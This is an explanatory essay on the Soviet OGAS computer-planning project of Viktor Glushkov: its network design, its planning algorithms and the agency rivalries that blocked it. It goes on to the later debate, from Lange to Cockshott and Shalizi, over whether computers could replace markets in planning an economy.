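# Glushkov's OGAS and the question of whether AI could plan an economy

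## What OGAS was meant to do

OGAS, the All-State Automated System, was a Soviet project for a nationwide computer network that would gather economic data and help plan and run the economy. Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982), a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began work on it in 1962 and promoted it until his death. It was to run on a physical network called the Unified State Network of Computing Centres, or EGSVTs from its Russian initials. The Soviet government never built the system Glushkov designed. In 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, chose a reduced version instead.

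### Planning by material balances

Gosplan, the state planning committee, planned what Soviet industry made and who received it. For each major good, its staff kept a material balance, a table with the expected supply on one side (production, stocks, imports) and the planned uses on the other (other industries, households, exports, reserves). If the planned uses exceeded the supply, the planners raised output targets or cut allocations until the two sides matched.

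But the balances depended on one another. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, making a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and the plan calls for 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal for final use. Making that steel adds 50 tonnes to the coal target, and making the coal for final use adds 5 tonnes to the steel target. These additions require more coal and steel in turn, and the totals settle at about 110.5 tonnes of steel and 105.3 of coal. A person can work this out by hand in a few minutes for two goods, but a full table of which goods go into which has n² entries for n goods, so ten times as many goods can mean a hundred times as many links. As the economy grew, Gosplan's staff had time for only a few rounds of correction before a plan had to go out.

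Economists knew a shorter way, which was to solve for all the outputs at once. If x is the list of total outputs, y the list of final uses and A the table of inputs per unit of output, then x = Ax + y, which solves to x = (I − A)⁻¹y. Wassily Leontief published tables of this kind for the American economy in 1936. Solving the equations for hundreds of goods takes a computer, but by Glushkov's account the Soviet planning and statistics agencies were still using mechanical calculators from 1939 when he began.

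An older theoretical problem, the socialist calculation problem, lay behind the practical difficulty. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without markets for capital goods, planners could not tell which uses of an economy's resources were worth their cost. Friedrich Hayek later added that the knowledge they would need is scattered among too many people to reach one planner.

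### Kitov's network

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies, seemed to offer Soviet planners a way forward, but under Stalin it was officially a bourgeois pseudoscience. Boris Malinovsky, a computer designer who worked under Glushkov, writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, read Norbert Wiener's founding book on the subject in 1952 and concluded that the official view was wrong. Kitov drafted an article defending cybernetics and argued for it at seminars for three years. In August 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he published the article in the country's leading philosophy journal with the mathematicians Alexei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev as co-authors. After that, Soviet scientists could work on cybernetics openly.

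Kitov soon turned to the economy. In an essay on cybernetics and economic management, *Кибернетика и управление народным хозяйством*, he wrote that control processes matter more as production expands and the economy becomes more complicated. *Кибернетика и демократическое управление экономикой* (Глушкова, Жабин and colleagues, 2017), a Russian-language book sympathetic to OGAS, traces his plan for a network to a 1958 booklet. In the booklet, Kitov proposed linking separate computing centres by telephone and telegraph into one system, which would collect figures on each enterprise's materials, money and labour for planning. The machines would form a hierarchy matching the ministries or the regions, with some direct lines between enterprises that worked together.

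Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in January 1959, and the leadership agreed to bring computers into the economy faster but not to build a national network. That autumn he wrote again and enclosed a full project, later nicknamed the Red Book. It would have joined all the country's computers into a single network of centres under the Ministry of Defence. In peacetime the centres would serve both the army and the economy, and in an emergency they would switch entirely to defence. Kitov reasoned that the Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States and could make up some of the difference by concentrating them where military staff kept them running.

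The Red Book also criticised the Defence Ministry for its slowness with computers, and a commission from that ministry reviewed it. The authorities rejected the project, expelled Kitov from the Party and removed him from his post at the ministry's computing centre, which he had founded. Malinovsky blames officials who feared losing power. He may be right, but the report's criticism of the ministry that reviewed it was probably enough to get it rejected.

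### Glushkov and the Kiev institute

Glushkov knew what had happened to Kitov, who became his deputy in Moscow for defence work in the early 1960s. Glushkov had come to Kiev in 1956 to take over a laboratory of at most forty people, what remained of the group that had built the first Soviet electronic computer. The laboratory grew into the computing centre of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and became the Institute of Cybernetics in February 1962.

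One of its early experiments bears directly on OGAS, because a computer that could process data from the middle of an ocean could also process data from a distant factory. Glushkov describes the experiment in the memoir he dictated in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, published in Ukrainian as *Спогади Віктора Глушкова*. His staff took readings from instruments on a buoy in the Atlantic and sent them by radio to a research ship, and from there directly to a computer in Kiev, which processed them as they arrived.

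In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to start on a computerised control system for the economy, and the government put him in charge of a commission to prepare a decree. The economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students had already proposed large state computing centres in the main cities, where economists would bring their problems, run their calculations and take the results home. Glushkov wanted the data to be transmitted instead, so that economists would not have to travel. He spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic statistics, studying its work. He also sat in on the work of Gosplan and, by his own count, visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone.

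### The network

Accounts differ on how many centres the network was to have. In the English text of his memoir, printed by Malinovsky, Glushkov says the first draft of the EGSVTs called for nearly a hundred centres in large industrial cities, but later in the memoir he mentions "one to two hundred". The often-cited figure of two hundred regional centres is the top of that range. Below these centres, he counts twenty thousand smaller points at large enterprises, ministries and hubs that would serve groups of small enterprises. Malinovsky's own introduction gives ten thousand local centres, but Glushkov is the better authority on his own design.

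The memoir describes two levels. The design principles that Glushkov published in 1974, listed by Глушкова and colleagues, include a third level, a main centre in Moscow. Glushkov planned to put it close to the central government bodies and connect it to their computing centres by broadband lines.

Data would enter OGAS at the lowest level, where a large factory would have its own automated management system (ASU). Glushkov wanted the factory's clerks to produce the accounting document and the machine-readable record in one step. The factory would keep a single store of data for all its management tasks and send in only the changes, because input was the slow part of computing then. The local points would pass on figures about output, stocks, equipment and labour, and the larger centres would keep them in data banks.

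Glushkov planned to link the main centres by message switching, in which each message carries its own address and passes from centre to centre, so two users do not have to hold a line open between them. He also wanted wide-band channels fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto a tape in Moscow without loss of speed. Anyone with the right to do so would be able to call up any item in the data banks from any terminal, after an automatic identity check. For the planners, the largest change was that a figure would no longer have to pass through a district office, a regional office and a ministry, and be added to other figures at each stage, before Gosplan could see it.

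Plans and orders would go down the same lines. The data stored at the lower levels was to include a running forecast for each industry, the five-year and one-year plans, and the decrees and instructions in force. Under a later draft, from 1980, Gosplan would start from the final output it wanted, calculate the total output needed, and divide this among the industries as targets. Computers would then compare actual production with the plan, identify departures, and help managers correct them before the plan period ended.

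Two of the 1974 principles mattered politically. First, if the government created a ministry or moved a factory between ministries, the network would keep its structure and only the subscriber's label would change. Second, the ministries' computing centres would have to follow OGAS's methods. Ministries that ran their own systems stood to lose by this, as did an agency already in charge of the country's statistics.

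Glushkov also required that the data from below be complete, objective and timely. A network can do a good deal to make data complete and timely. Making it objective is harder, because a factory director whose next target depends on his reported capacity has a reason to understate it, and a faster connection to Moscow doesn't change that.

### Electronic payments

The first design included electronic money, which would have replaced cash with entries in the network. Malinovsky mentions it alongside Glushkov's ideas for fairer distribution and for a system to prevent graft and money-laundering. These ideas are connected because a payment that passes through a state computer leaves a record. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but advised Glushkov to remove this part. He thought it would only stir up controversy, and the planning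 models would work without it. Glushkov agreed and proposed the idea to the Party's Central Committee in a separate letter. The committee discussed it several times but never decided. The idea returned in the 1980 draft, under which citizens would pay for all goods and services without cash.

### How a computer would help to make a plan

The 1964 draft also contained a set of mathematical models for managing the economy, but the reviewing commission removed them. According to Glushkov, the pages were burned as top secret, and his institute could not keep a copy or reconstruct them. His intentions can only be inferred from his later work, above all the book *Macroeconomic Models and Principles of OGAS Construction* (1975). Pikhorovich (2022), in *Glushkov and His Ideas*, says the book covers forecasting, models for day-to-day planning, and labour and pay, and is based on some fifteen years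 of experience with computers in management.

The core of the new planning was to be DISPLAN, short for "dialogue planning system", which Glushkov first proposed in 1973 and described at more length in articles of 1980. From those articles Глушкова and colleagues reconstruct a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Factories and institutes supply norms, meaning the amount of each input per unit of output. The system combines these level by level, from the workshop upwards, into one set for the whole plan.
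2. The planners enter the final output they want. The computer works out the total output and the resources that this requires, in tonnes, cubic metres or rubles as suits the good.
3. The computer lists what is left over and what falls short. With B for the resources needed per unit of output and R for the resources available, the shortages are the positive entries of Bx − R.
4. The planners take the largest shortage and propose a remedy, such as saving the material, finishing a new plant sooner or changing what the country imports. They attach each proposal to the people who would carry it out.
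5. The computer recalculates. Once that shortage is smaller than the others, the planners move on to the next.

OGAS was meant to speed up the old method of material balances. Planners would see immediately how a correction to one good affected every other, instead of waiting weeks for paperwork to pass between departments. They could also keep revising the ten-year, five-year and one-year plans together as new information came in.

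It also left people to choose the final output, decide whether to meet a steel shortage with a new mill or with imports, and judge when the plan was good enough. In Pikhorovich's summary, Glushkov thought of the computer as a tool that strengthens the brain, much as a hammer strengthens the hand. Glushkov called the search for remedies "practical optimisation". A plan without shortages is one the country can carry out, but it may not be the best one. Choosing between the mill and the imports raises Mises's question again, because a planner needs to know what the country would give up for each, and a list of shortages in tonnes does not show that.

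Glushkov's institute got DISPLAN running. One version, adopted for the Ukrainian republic's automated management system, handled up to 1,200 items and 100 kinds of resource. These items were broad groups of goods rather than the specific bolts and bearings that factories order from one another. The trial also showed that obtaining reliable norms would take a lot of preparatory work.

### The second information barrier

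In the mid-1970s, Glushkov explained why he thought such a system was necessary to the journalist Vitaly Moev, for a book of interviews. In Pikhorovich's retelling, he argued that humanity had met two "information barriers", points at which the task of running an economy outgrew the means of running it. The first came when the clan economy broke up and nobody could see the whole of it any longer. People got past it with two inventions, money and trade being one and the hierarchy of managers the other. The second barrier began to appear in the 1930s. Glushkov thought that money and hierarchy were no longer enough by then, and that the computer would get people past this barrier.

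Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy took about 10¹⁴ mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and about 10¹⁶ by the mid-1970s. He assumed that a person without a machine can do about a million operations a year, or one every seven seconds through a working year of 2,000 hours, which is a fair pace for hand arithmetic. At that rate, managing the economy by hand would have taken ten billion people in the mid-1970s, when the world had about four billion. In the 1930s it would have taken a hundred million, well over half of the Soviet population of the time, which is why he put the start of the barrier in the 1930s.

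The task looked possible for computers. Performing 10¹⁶ operations in a year requires about 320 million a second. The BESM-6, the best Soviet machine of the period, performed about one million a second, so about 320 of them running day and night would have been enough. Soviet factories built around 350 in twenty years, which together were slower than an ordinary laptop is now.

The operation count is a strong argument against planning by hand, even if the true figure was ten times smaller. It is a weaker argument against markets, because the ten billion clerks are needed only if somebody tries to calculate the whole economy explicitly. In a market, each buyer and seller works out a small part and sees the rest only as prices. The count does not support Glushkov's separate claim that money had stopped being enough. It also leaves out the work of getting true figures from the factories, since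 it starts with the data already in the machine.

### What it would cost

In his memoir, Glushkov recalled giving Kosygin a preliminary estimate that OGAS would cost 20 billion rubles, with the main part of the work spread over three five-year plans. The first five years would take 5 billion and bring back more than 5 billion by their end, so the programme would pay for itself as it went. After all three plans, it would have brought in at least 100 billion, which he considered a cautious figure. Some accounts mistake this return for the cost. His condition was that the state organise and fund OGAS as it had the nuclear and space programmes. He told Kosygin that it would be harder than both of those combined, because it involved industry, trade, planning and administration at once.

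These figures come from Glushkov, the project's chief advocate, who was recalling them nearly twenty years later, and no finished system ever tested them. The official draft of 1980 projected a much lower return. It put spending by 1990 at 75 billion rubles, equal to 5.8 per cent of all Soviet budget spending in the previous five years, and the cost of automating everything, including public services, at up to 200 billion. It estimated the total gain by 1990 at between 75 and 105 billion, or between one and one and a half rubles for each ruble spent, where Glushkov had promised five. By then the project had become a computer service for the existing ministries and kept little of his plan to reform how they worked. Glushkov was still the project's scientific director, but he did not sign the draft.

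## Why OGAS was never built

In October 1970, the Politburo chose a reduced plan over Glushkov's. Soviet officials went on designing OGAS for another ten years, and the government approved the result, though popular accounts often end the story in 1970. The fullest record is the historian Alexei Kuteinikov's dissertation, *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой* (2011), which draws on declassified files of the government, Gosplan and the State Committee for Science and Technology.

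### The first design, 1963–1965

On 21 May 1963 the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree on bringing computers and ASUs into the economy. That September they set up a scientific council under Glushkov to design the network. The preliminary design of 1964 proposed a new state committee to run all the computing centres and allowed a ministry to have a separate system only in exceptional cases.

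The design was also meant to free up to a million people from accounting, statistics, planning and supply, so they could retrain and move into production. This was a selling point for the economy as a whole, but the heads of those offices stood to lose most of their staff. Kuteinikov judged that the scientists had worked out what industry needed but ignored what the separate agencies wanted.

In July 1965 the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the government's inner cabinet, rejected the design. It sent the project to several agencies to be reworked, chiefly the Central Statistical Administration, whose job OGAS would largely have taken over. Glushkov recalled that its head, Vladimir Starovsky, had defended the agency by saying that Lenin had founded it and that it coped with its tasks. The records of the top-level discussions are closed, so Kuteinikov doesn't claim to know exactly why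 the leadership refused.

The economic reform associated with Kosygin, by then prime minister, followed two months later. His decree of September 1965, *On Improving Industrial Management*, based the assessment of factories less on gross output and more on sales and profit, and gave their managers more say over wages and investment. The reform also abolished the regional economic councils that Khrushchev had created in 1957 and brought back the central ministries. This reorganization damaged the network more than the profit targets did. Glushkov's group had planned a computing centre for each economic region to collect data from all its factories, but several dozen ministries now ran industry, each with factories across the country.

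### The agencies' versions, 1966–1969

The Central Statistical Administration drafted a plan to build the network from its own data-processing stations. In autumn 1966 a state commission at Gosplan reviewed the draft on the orders of Gosplan's chairman, Nikolai Baibakov. Gosplan itself proposed putting computers in all the ministries and their departments. Kuteinikov concludes that both plans went against the 1964 design, because each agency wanted computers for the work it already did and neither meant to automate the management of the economy. Official papers from these years dropped the word "unified" from the network's name.

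By the end of the 1960s the Soviet leadership was interested in OGAS again. It was retreating from the 1965 reform towards stronger central control, and Soviet factories were preparing to mass-produce computers with integrated circuits. The leadership had also learned about ARPANET, the network that the American Defense Department launched in 1969 and from which the internet later grew. Archival evidence indicates that this news helped put OGAS back on the agenda, although a *Times Higher Education* review of a book on OGAS suggests that ARPANET "signed the death warrant" for the project.

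### The Politburo meeting of 1970

Almost everything known about the meeting comes from Glushkov's memoir, which he dictated more than eleven years later. The usual date, 1 October, is inferred from his recollection that Kosygin was in Egypt for the funeral of President Nasser, who died on 28 September and was buried on 1 October. Kuteinikov compared the memoir with the decree that followed and concluded only that the meeting took place between 28 September and 8 October.

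Glushkov says the Politburo had agreed in principle at an earlier session that the country needed OGAS. The argument was about who would run it. He asked for a State Committee for the Improvement of Management, with a research centre of ten to fifteen institutes under it, and for one member of the Politburo to take personal responsibility for OGAS. The heads of the nuclear and space programmes had patrons of that rank who could settle a dispute in a day, and he thought the system would need one even more. Every member of the preparatory commission signed the proposal except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

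Brezhnev was also away, in Baku, so Mikhail Suslov chaired the meeting. Baibakov spoke in favour and said that if the only objection was the number of new officials, he would find the staff by closing or merging three ministries. Konstantin Rudnev, the minister for instrument-making, had signed the proposal but now thought it might be premature. Garbuzov then described a poultry farm near Minsk where a simple computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate its poultry farms first and think about a national system afterwards.

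The Politburo adopted a counter-proposal that kept the network but dropped most of what Glushkov wanted it for, including the economic models. It replaced the proposed state committee with a department of the existing State Committee for Science and Technology, and the proposed research centre with a single institute. By Glushkov's account, Suslov admitted that they might be making a mistake but said the full plan was too revolutionary to carry out yet. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such difficulty by the late 1970s that they would have to return to the plan.

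The decree of 8 October 1970 and the new institute are on record, but the hens, Baibakov's offer, Suslov's remark and Glushkov's warning rest on Glushkov's memory alone. The warning is especially open to doubt, because Glushkov, speaking in 1982, would have been glad to have given it. He was certainly wrong to remember that the draft directives for the next Party Congress were already in print when the Politburo met. Gosplan did not finish them until 16 January 1971, according to Alexei Safronov's study of how Gosplan worked, *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период* (2021).

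Glushkov gives a second explanation of Garbuzov's part, which he says he heard some two years later. Garbuzov supposedly told Kosygin that the new committee would let the Party's Central Committee check how well Kosygin was running the economy. This is hearsay, but it would explain the outcome better than the poultry farm story does. Kosygin had commissioned the project himself, but he had little reason to support a body that would supervise him.

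### From 1970 to the end

The 24th Party Congress endorsed a nationwide automated system in spring 1971. The name OGAS dates from these years, after the meeting that supposedly ended the project. Glushkov's group again led the design, and Kuteinikov shows that this time it let the ministries keep their own computing centres alongside the shared ones, as they had asked. The plan for 1990 called for 200 shared centres, 2,500 centres for groups of enterprises and 22,500 for single organisations. The network would now cost eight times as much as in the first design.

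The designers signed the final version of the design on 20 December 1980 and the government approved it. A year later officials outlined a long-term programme for building it. Glushkov died in January 1982. The project stopped under Gorbachev, for two reasons. The law on state enterprises of June 1987 replaced compulsory plan targets with state orders and let factories sell the rest of their output themselves, so there was much less for a central system to plan. By then the design was also out of date, because it relied on large shared machines and the West had moved on to personal computers. The government no longer had the money to redesign it.

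### What the Soviet Union built instead

Between 1966 and June 1984, Soviet organisations set up 6,900 automated management systems (ASUs), of which more than 3,300 were in enterprises and about 3,200 in ministries and other agencies. Construction of the network meant to join them began only in the late 1970s and produced 21 main centres, which served just over 2,000 enterprises and organisations. In December 1978, computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data. Kuteinikov, the source of these figures, adds that a typical ASU took five to ten years to design, stood idle much of the time and did little to improve management.

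The best-known factory system was at the Lviv television factory. Glushkov's institute began developing it in 1965, after his first design for the national network had stalled, and it was working by 1967. The gains usually quoted for it are a 7 per cent rise in output and a 20 per cent fall in stocks. It is not clear who measured these or against what, so they are best treated as promotional claims. Glushkov's team won a Ukrainian state prize for the system in 1970.

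Glushkov had intended the Lviv system as a model that other factories could copy. In his memoir he estimates that a standard system took 25 to 30 times as much initial research as a system for one factory, since it had to include methods that Lviv would never use. After a second model system, at the Kuntsevo radio factory in Moscow, his institute obtained signed orders for 600 systems in nine ministries to follow the Kuntsevo design. Only one ministry actually used the design, and it had started late and had no system of its own to protect. Others put the Kuntsevo label on what they had already built.

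Gosplan's planners also began developing their own computer system in the late 1960s. Safronov interviewed Vladimir Kossov, who worked at Gosplan from 1966 to 1981, mostly as deputy head of the department that put the whole plan together. Kossov thought the system had two real benefits. It tracked calculations as they passed between departments, so everyone could see who was late. It also made posting the plan to factories faster. The volumes of a full five-year plan stood a metre and a half high, and every year clerks cut the tables into single lines, put each factory's lines into an envelope and checked that the envelopes had arrived. This took more than three weeks, so factories worked through most of January without knowing their targets for the year. Once the tables were in a computer, the job took three days.

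The system could also search for the best way to carry out a plan, which was closer to what Glushkov had in mind. Kossov thought this mattered less, because the Politburo had already made the main decisions. The calculations could miss things that the planners knew. V. B. Bezrukov, who headed Gosplan's computing centre in the late 1980s, remembered a specialist saying that two roads in a computed transport plan were useless because a cement lorry could not cross the bridges. The mathematics was correct, but nobody had entered data about the bridges. New planners learned such facts from older ones, and the knowledge was lost when somebody retired before passing it on.

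### Competing agencies

Rivalry between agencies best explains this record. In *InterNyet* (2008), Slava Gerovitch followed the proposals through Party and government agencies and argued that each agency reshaped them to protect its own power. Kuteinikov reached the same conclusion from the archives three years later and called departmental interest the main brake on the project. The drafts of 1966–69 are the strongest evidence for this, because they show what the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan did when each could write its own version.

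Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), turned this into a more general claim. The Soviet state was formally a hierarchy under the Politburo, but Peters argues that in practice it was a heterarchy, an organisation with several competing and shifting lines of authority, in which no one body could make the others cooperate. The Americans meanwhile built ARPANET with well-managed state subsidies and researchers who worked together. This reversed the Cold War stereotype of competitive capitalists and cooperative socialists. Peters's work is not fully independent of Gerovitch's, since Peters describes receiving a draft of *InterNyet* while still searching the Moscow archives in 2008.

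Safronov's interviews, which came later, support Peters on the weakness of the centre. Baibakov, the chairman of Gosplan, once tried to have a furnace built for remelting titanium shavings, which would obviously have saved titanium, but he could not get the design work into the plan of the research institute responsible. Glushkov, a mathematician from Kiev, had less power than Baibakov and so was unlikely to succeed in imposing a single system on every ministry.

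The comparison with ARPANET is less convincing. ARPANET connected research computers so that scientists could share them, and one agency paid for it. It was not used to plan factory production, and no American ministry lost power because of it. A closer comparison is with the Soviet military, which in the 1950s built computerised control systems for air and missile defence that worked well. There too, a single customer with money and authority wanted the result. This suggests that the Soviet state could build such systems when they answered to one authority, and that OGAS was difficult because it answered to dozens.

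Socialists and defenders of markets can both object to Peters's comparison of Soviet ministries to capitalists. A defender of markets would say that ministries fighting over budgets were nothing like capitalists, because they had no prices by which to judge what a computing centre was worth and could not go bankrupt for building a bad one. On this view, they fought because politics had to settle questions that a market would otherwise settle. A socialist would say that a plan any ministry can obstruct is hardly a plan, so the failure of OGAS counts against Soviet bureaucracy but is weak evidence about socialism.

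Peters's argument offers one answer to both objections, that "market" and "state" are poor guides to how institutions behave. The American network needed public money, and the Soviet one failed among officials who pursued private interests. This is a good reply to the claim that a state cannot build a computer network, but a weak one to the first objection, because ARPANET never had to allocate goods such as steel.

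### Fear of exposure

In Kuteinikov's summary, the economist Grigory Khanin argues that officials had reason to fear OGAS because scientists could have used it to uncover huge distortions in the economic statistics, and the bureaucracy would have lost its monopoly on information. In 1987, Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an estimate that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, while the official figure was about ninetyfold.

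OGAS would not have exposed every false report, because false reports would have entered the network along with true ones. But a system that held both the supplier's and the buyer's records of a delivery would have made some of them easy to catch. It is therefore believable that officials opposed OGAS because they feared exposure. No document shows an official admitting this, though nobody would expect one to.

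### The economists and the foreign press

Glushkov put much of the blame on the economists behind the 1965 reform. He said they had persuaded Kosygin that their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree, while OGAS would cost billions. The timing fits the rejection of July 1965 but not the one in 1970, when the leadership refused the full plan even though it was abandoning the reform. Some planners disliked the reform as much as Glushkov did, though for their own reasons. Kossov told Safronov that Gosplan's staff knew how to get what they wanted from a factory under the old rules, and that the factories' new freedom made part of this skill worthless.

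Glushkov also blamed Western newspapers. He remembered a *Washington Post* article that said he wanted to replace the Kremlin's leaders with computers, and a *Guardian* article that presented the network as a way for the KGB to watch everyone. He believed the articles were meant to turn first the leadership and then the intelligentsia against him. His own account is the only evidence that they influenced a decision, and this is the weakest of the explanations.

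### Too few computers

The Soviet Union was also short of computers. The most often quoted figures are 5,500 in use there in 1970, against 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, an online history of Soviet computing, takes them from a census of January 1970 but does not say who carried it out. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) separately estimated that the Soviet Union made about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969 and the United States 90,000, including any that no longer worked. The two Soviet figures can't both be exact unless imports made up the difference, because the number in use is higher than the number made. Both sources still put the American figure at more than ten times the Soviet one.

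Soviet computers also had too little memory for large files of economic data, and their tape drives and printers kept breaking down, according to the CIA. Workers assembled some models largely by hand, so two computers of the same type might not run the same program. In a sample of 1,220 installations, only 40 per cent were in government offices or production organisations. If the same share held for the roughly 6,000 machines made by the end of 1970, about 2,400 were in such places, while the planned network was to have about 20,000 local points.

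This would have ruled out a complete OGAS in 1970, but not a start on one. ARPANET began with four computers. Glushkov had proposed to build OGAS over fifteen years, and Soviet industry produced better machines in that time, though far fewer than planned. The planning system also helped cause the shortage. As the CIA noted, computer factories earned rewards by meeting production targets and gained little from repairing machines or training users.

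### Which obstacles would any planner face?

Some of these obstacles were specific to the Soviet Union at the time. Another country with a planned economy could buy good computers. It would not have to abolish its regional authorities a year after designing a network around them, or publish growth figures that its officials are afraid to check. Glushkov's trouble with Kosygin, if the story is true, came from the division of power between the Soviet government and the Party.

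The ministries' resistance is harder to attribute to Soviet conditions. Any central planner has to get figures from existing organisations, and whoever holds the figures has some power over whoever needs them. A shared system removes that power and often eliminates jobs. Large companies meet the same resistance when they impose one computer system on all their divisions. Unlike the planner of a whole economy, however, they can sell or close a division and compare their costs with a competitor's.

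Two other difficulties would remain even if every ministry cooperated. A planner would still have to find out about the bridges and thousands of similar facts that nobody had thought to record. Kuteinikov also points out that OGAS could have made exact calculations without giving any factory a reason to work more efficiently or adopt a new technology. The 1965 reform had at least tried to give factories a reason by paying managers for profit, and Glushkov saw it as a rival to his network.

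## The case that computers could replace the market

In the 1930s, Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that a socialist state could not in practice calculate the right prices, because it would have to solve thousands of equations at once. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever was left over, and repeat until supply matched demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

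On this view, a market does the same work as a computer, but more slowly. Lange called it "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and thought it often did the work badly. When pork is expensive, for example, farmers may all raise more pigs, bring the price down when they sell them, and then all raise too few. A market also makes its corrections through real changes in price, each of which leaves somebody poorer, while a computer can make them before anyone has built or sold anything.

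Lange wanted to keep some role for markets. He expected shops to go on selling consumer goods at market prices, which would confirm or correct the computer's forecasts, and he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer. But he thought computers could plan long-term investment better than markets had, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions, as the television industry did when it created a demand for television sets. Planners could instead choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and calculate "shadow prices", which measure how much closer to the goal one more unit of each resource would bring the economy. All this assumes that somebody can write the equations down, which Hayek denied on the grounds that the necessary knowledge is dispersed among many people.

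### Planning in hours of labour

Lange's essay is a few pages long and contains no design for a planning system. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell supplied one in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Their planners would start from the consumer goods people want and work back to everything needed to make them.

The calculation is the one that Gosplan's staff never had time to finish. For the steel and coal in the earlier example, it comes down to two equations:

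steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 50 + 0.5 × steel

The computer puts a first guess into the right-hand sides, gets new totals, puts those back in, and repeats. If the first guess is just what consumers need, the totals go like this:

| Round | Steel (tonnes) | Coal (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 105 |
| 4 | 110.5 | 105.13 |
| 6 | 110.53 | 105.26 |

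The totals close in on the exact answer, and every two rounds make the error twenty times smaller.

The time needed to solve the equations for a whole economy depends heavily on the method. The school method, which eliminates one unknown at a time, takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of products. For a million products, a supercomputer of the 1980s would have needed about 1,600 years (the book says 16 thousand, an arithmetical slip). But most of the table is empty, because each product uses only a few of the others as inputs, and repeated substitution skips the empty entries. Cockshott and Cottrell assumed ten million products with 200 direct inputs each, and 100 rounds of substitution. A computer that carried out a billion instructions a second would finish in a little over half an hour. In a 2021 note, they pointed out that the fastest computers had become a hundred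 million times faster than that. Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy for a year would take 10¹⁶ operations, which one of these computers could do in about a tenth of a second.

The same method can calculate the total hours of labour needed to make each product. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 10 hours of direct work and a tonne of coal takes 4. Once the computer adds the work that went into the coal used to make steel and the steel used to produce coal, the totals are 12.6 hours for steel and 5.3 for coal. These "labour values" replace the market prices of inputs. Planners would allocate steel and machines to factories, which would not buy them.

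Consumers would still have a kind of market. Workers would earn one token for each hour worked, minus tax, and shops would set prices at which their stock just sells. If a product that took 10 hours to make sells for 12 tokens, people value it more than the labour it took, so the planners order more; they order less if it sells for 8. The gap between price and labour time resembles profit, but a factory cannot widen it by paying lower wages.

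Cockshott and Cottrell also proposed a way to collect the data. Each workplace would keep a model of its production on a personal computer and receive the current labour values of its inputs by teletext, a text service broadcast at the time on spare television capacity. When its figures changed, the workplace would telephone the centre. The workplaces would share the calculation, and a few broken computers would only leave some figures slightly out of date.

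The weak point of Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal is its use of labour time as the unit of value. If two products each take 10 hours to make but one uses up a rare metal, they still have the same labour value. Cockshott and Cottrell chose labour because they thought people's time mattered more than any one natural resource, but they conceded that energy might serve better in some circumstances. The economist Philipp Dapprich has since worked on adding environmental costs and opportunity costs (what society gives up by using a resource one way instead of another), as he explains to After the Oligarchy in *Philipp Dapprich Interview on Democratic Central Planning*. Mises had asked how planners would know those costs without a market for inputs.

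### Finding the best plan

Shadow prices would answer Mises, since they show what each scarce resource is worth to the plan. The planners would then have to solve a linear program, which means choosing the outputs that score highest without using more of any resource than there is. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), works out how long this would take. The essay discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, in which a character dismisses Glushkov's scheme because the best computer of the day would need a hundred million years to run it.

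Shalizi used the best guarantee then known for solving any linear program. The number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planners will accept. When m and n grow together, this is roughly n to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

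Shalizi took the number of products from the economist Alec Nove, who counted 12 million in the Soviet Union of 1983, with particular ball-bearings and sizes of brown shoe counted separately. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi assumed one second to give planning the benefit of the doubt. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two places as two goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables, and the time needed rises from one second to about a thousand years.

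Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. Calculating the best prices and leaving factories to respond to them is no easier than calculating the plan. Planners could split the economy into parts and solve each separately, but the parts compete for the same workers and materials. Shalizi observed that if planners ignore this competition, each part behaves much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts closely resemble the disorder of a market.

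### Sparse tables and faster machines

Readers told Shalizi that Cockshott had already used the empty entries in the table to show that planning was tractable. Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott had solved a different problem. Repeated substitution adds up what a plan requires once somebody has chosen the plan. Suppose a second kind of furnace makes steel with 0.3 tonnes of coal instead of 0.5 but uses more electricity. Substitution gives the totals for either furnace but doesn't show which is better, since that depends on how scarce coal is compared with electricity. Cockshott and Cottrell would compare the furnaces in hours of labour, which works as long as labour is the only thing in short supply.

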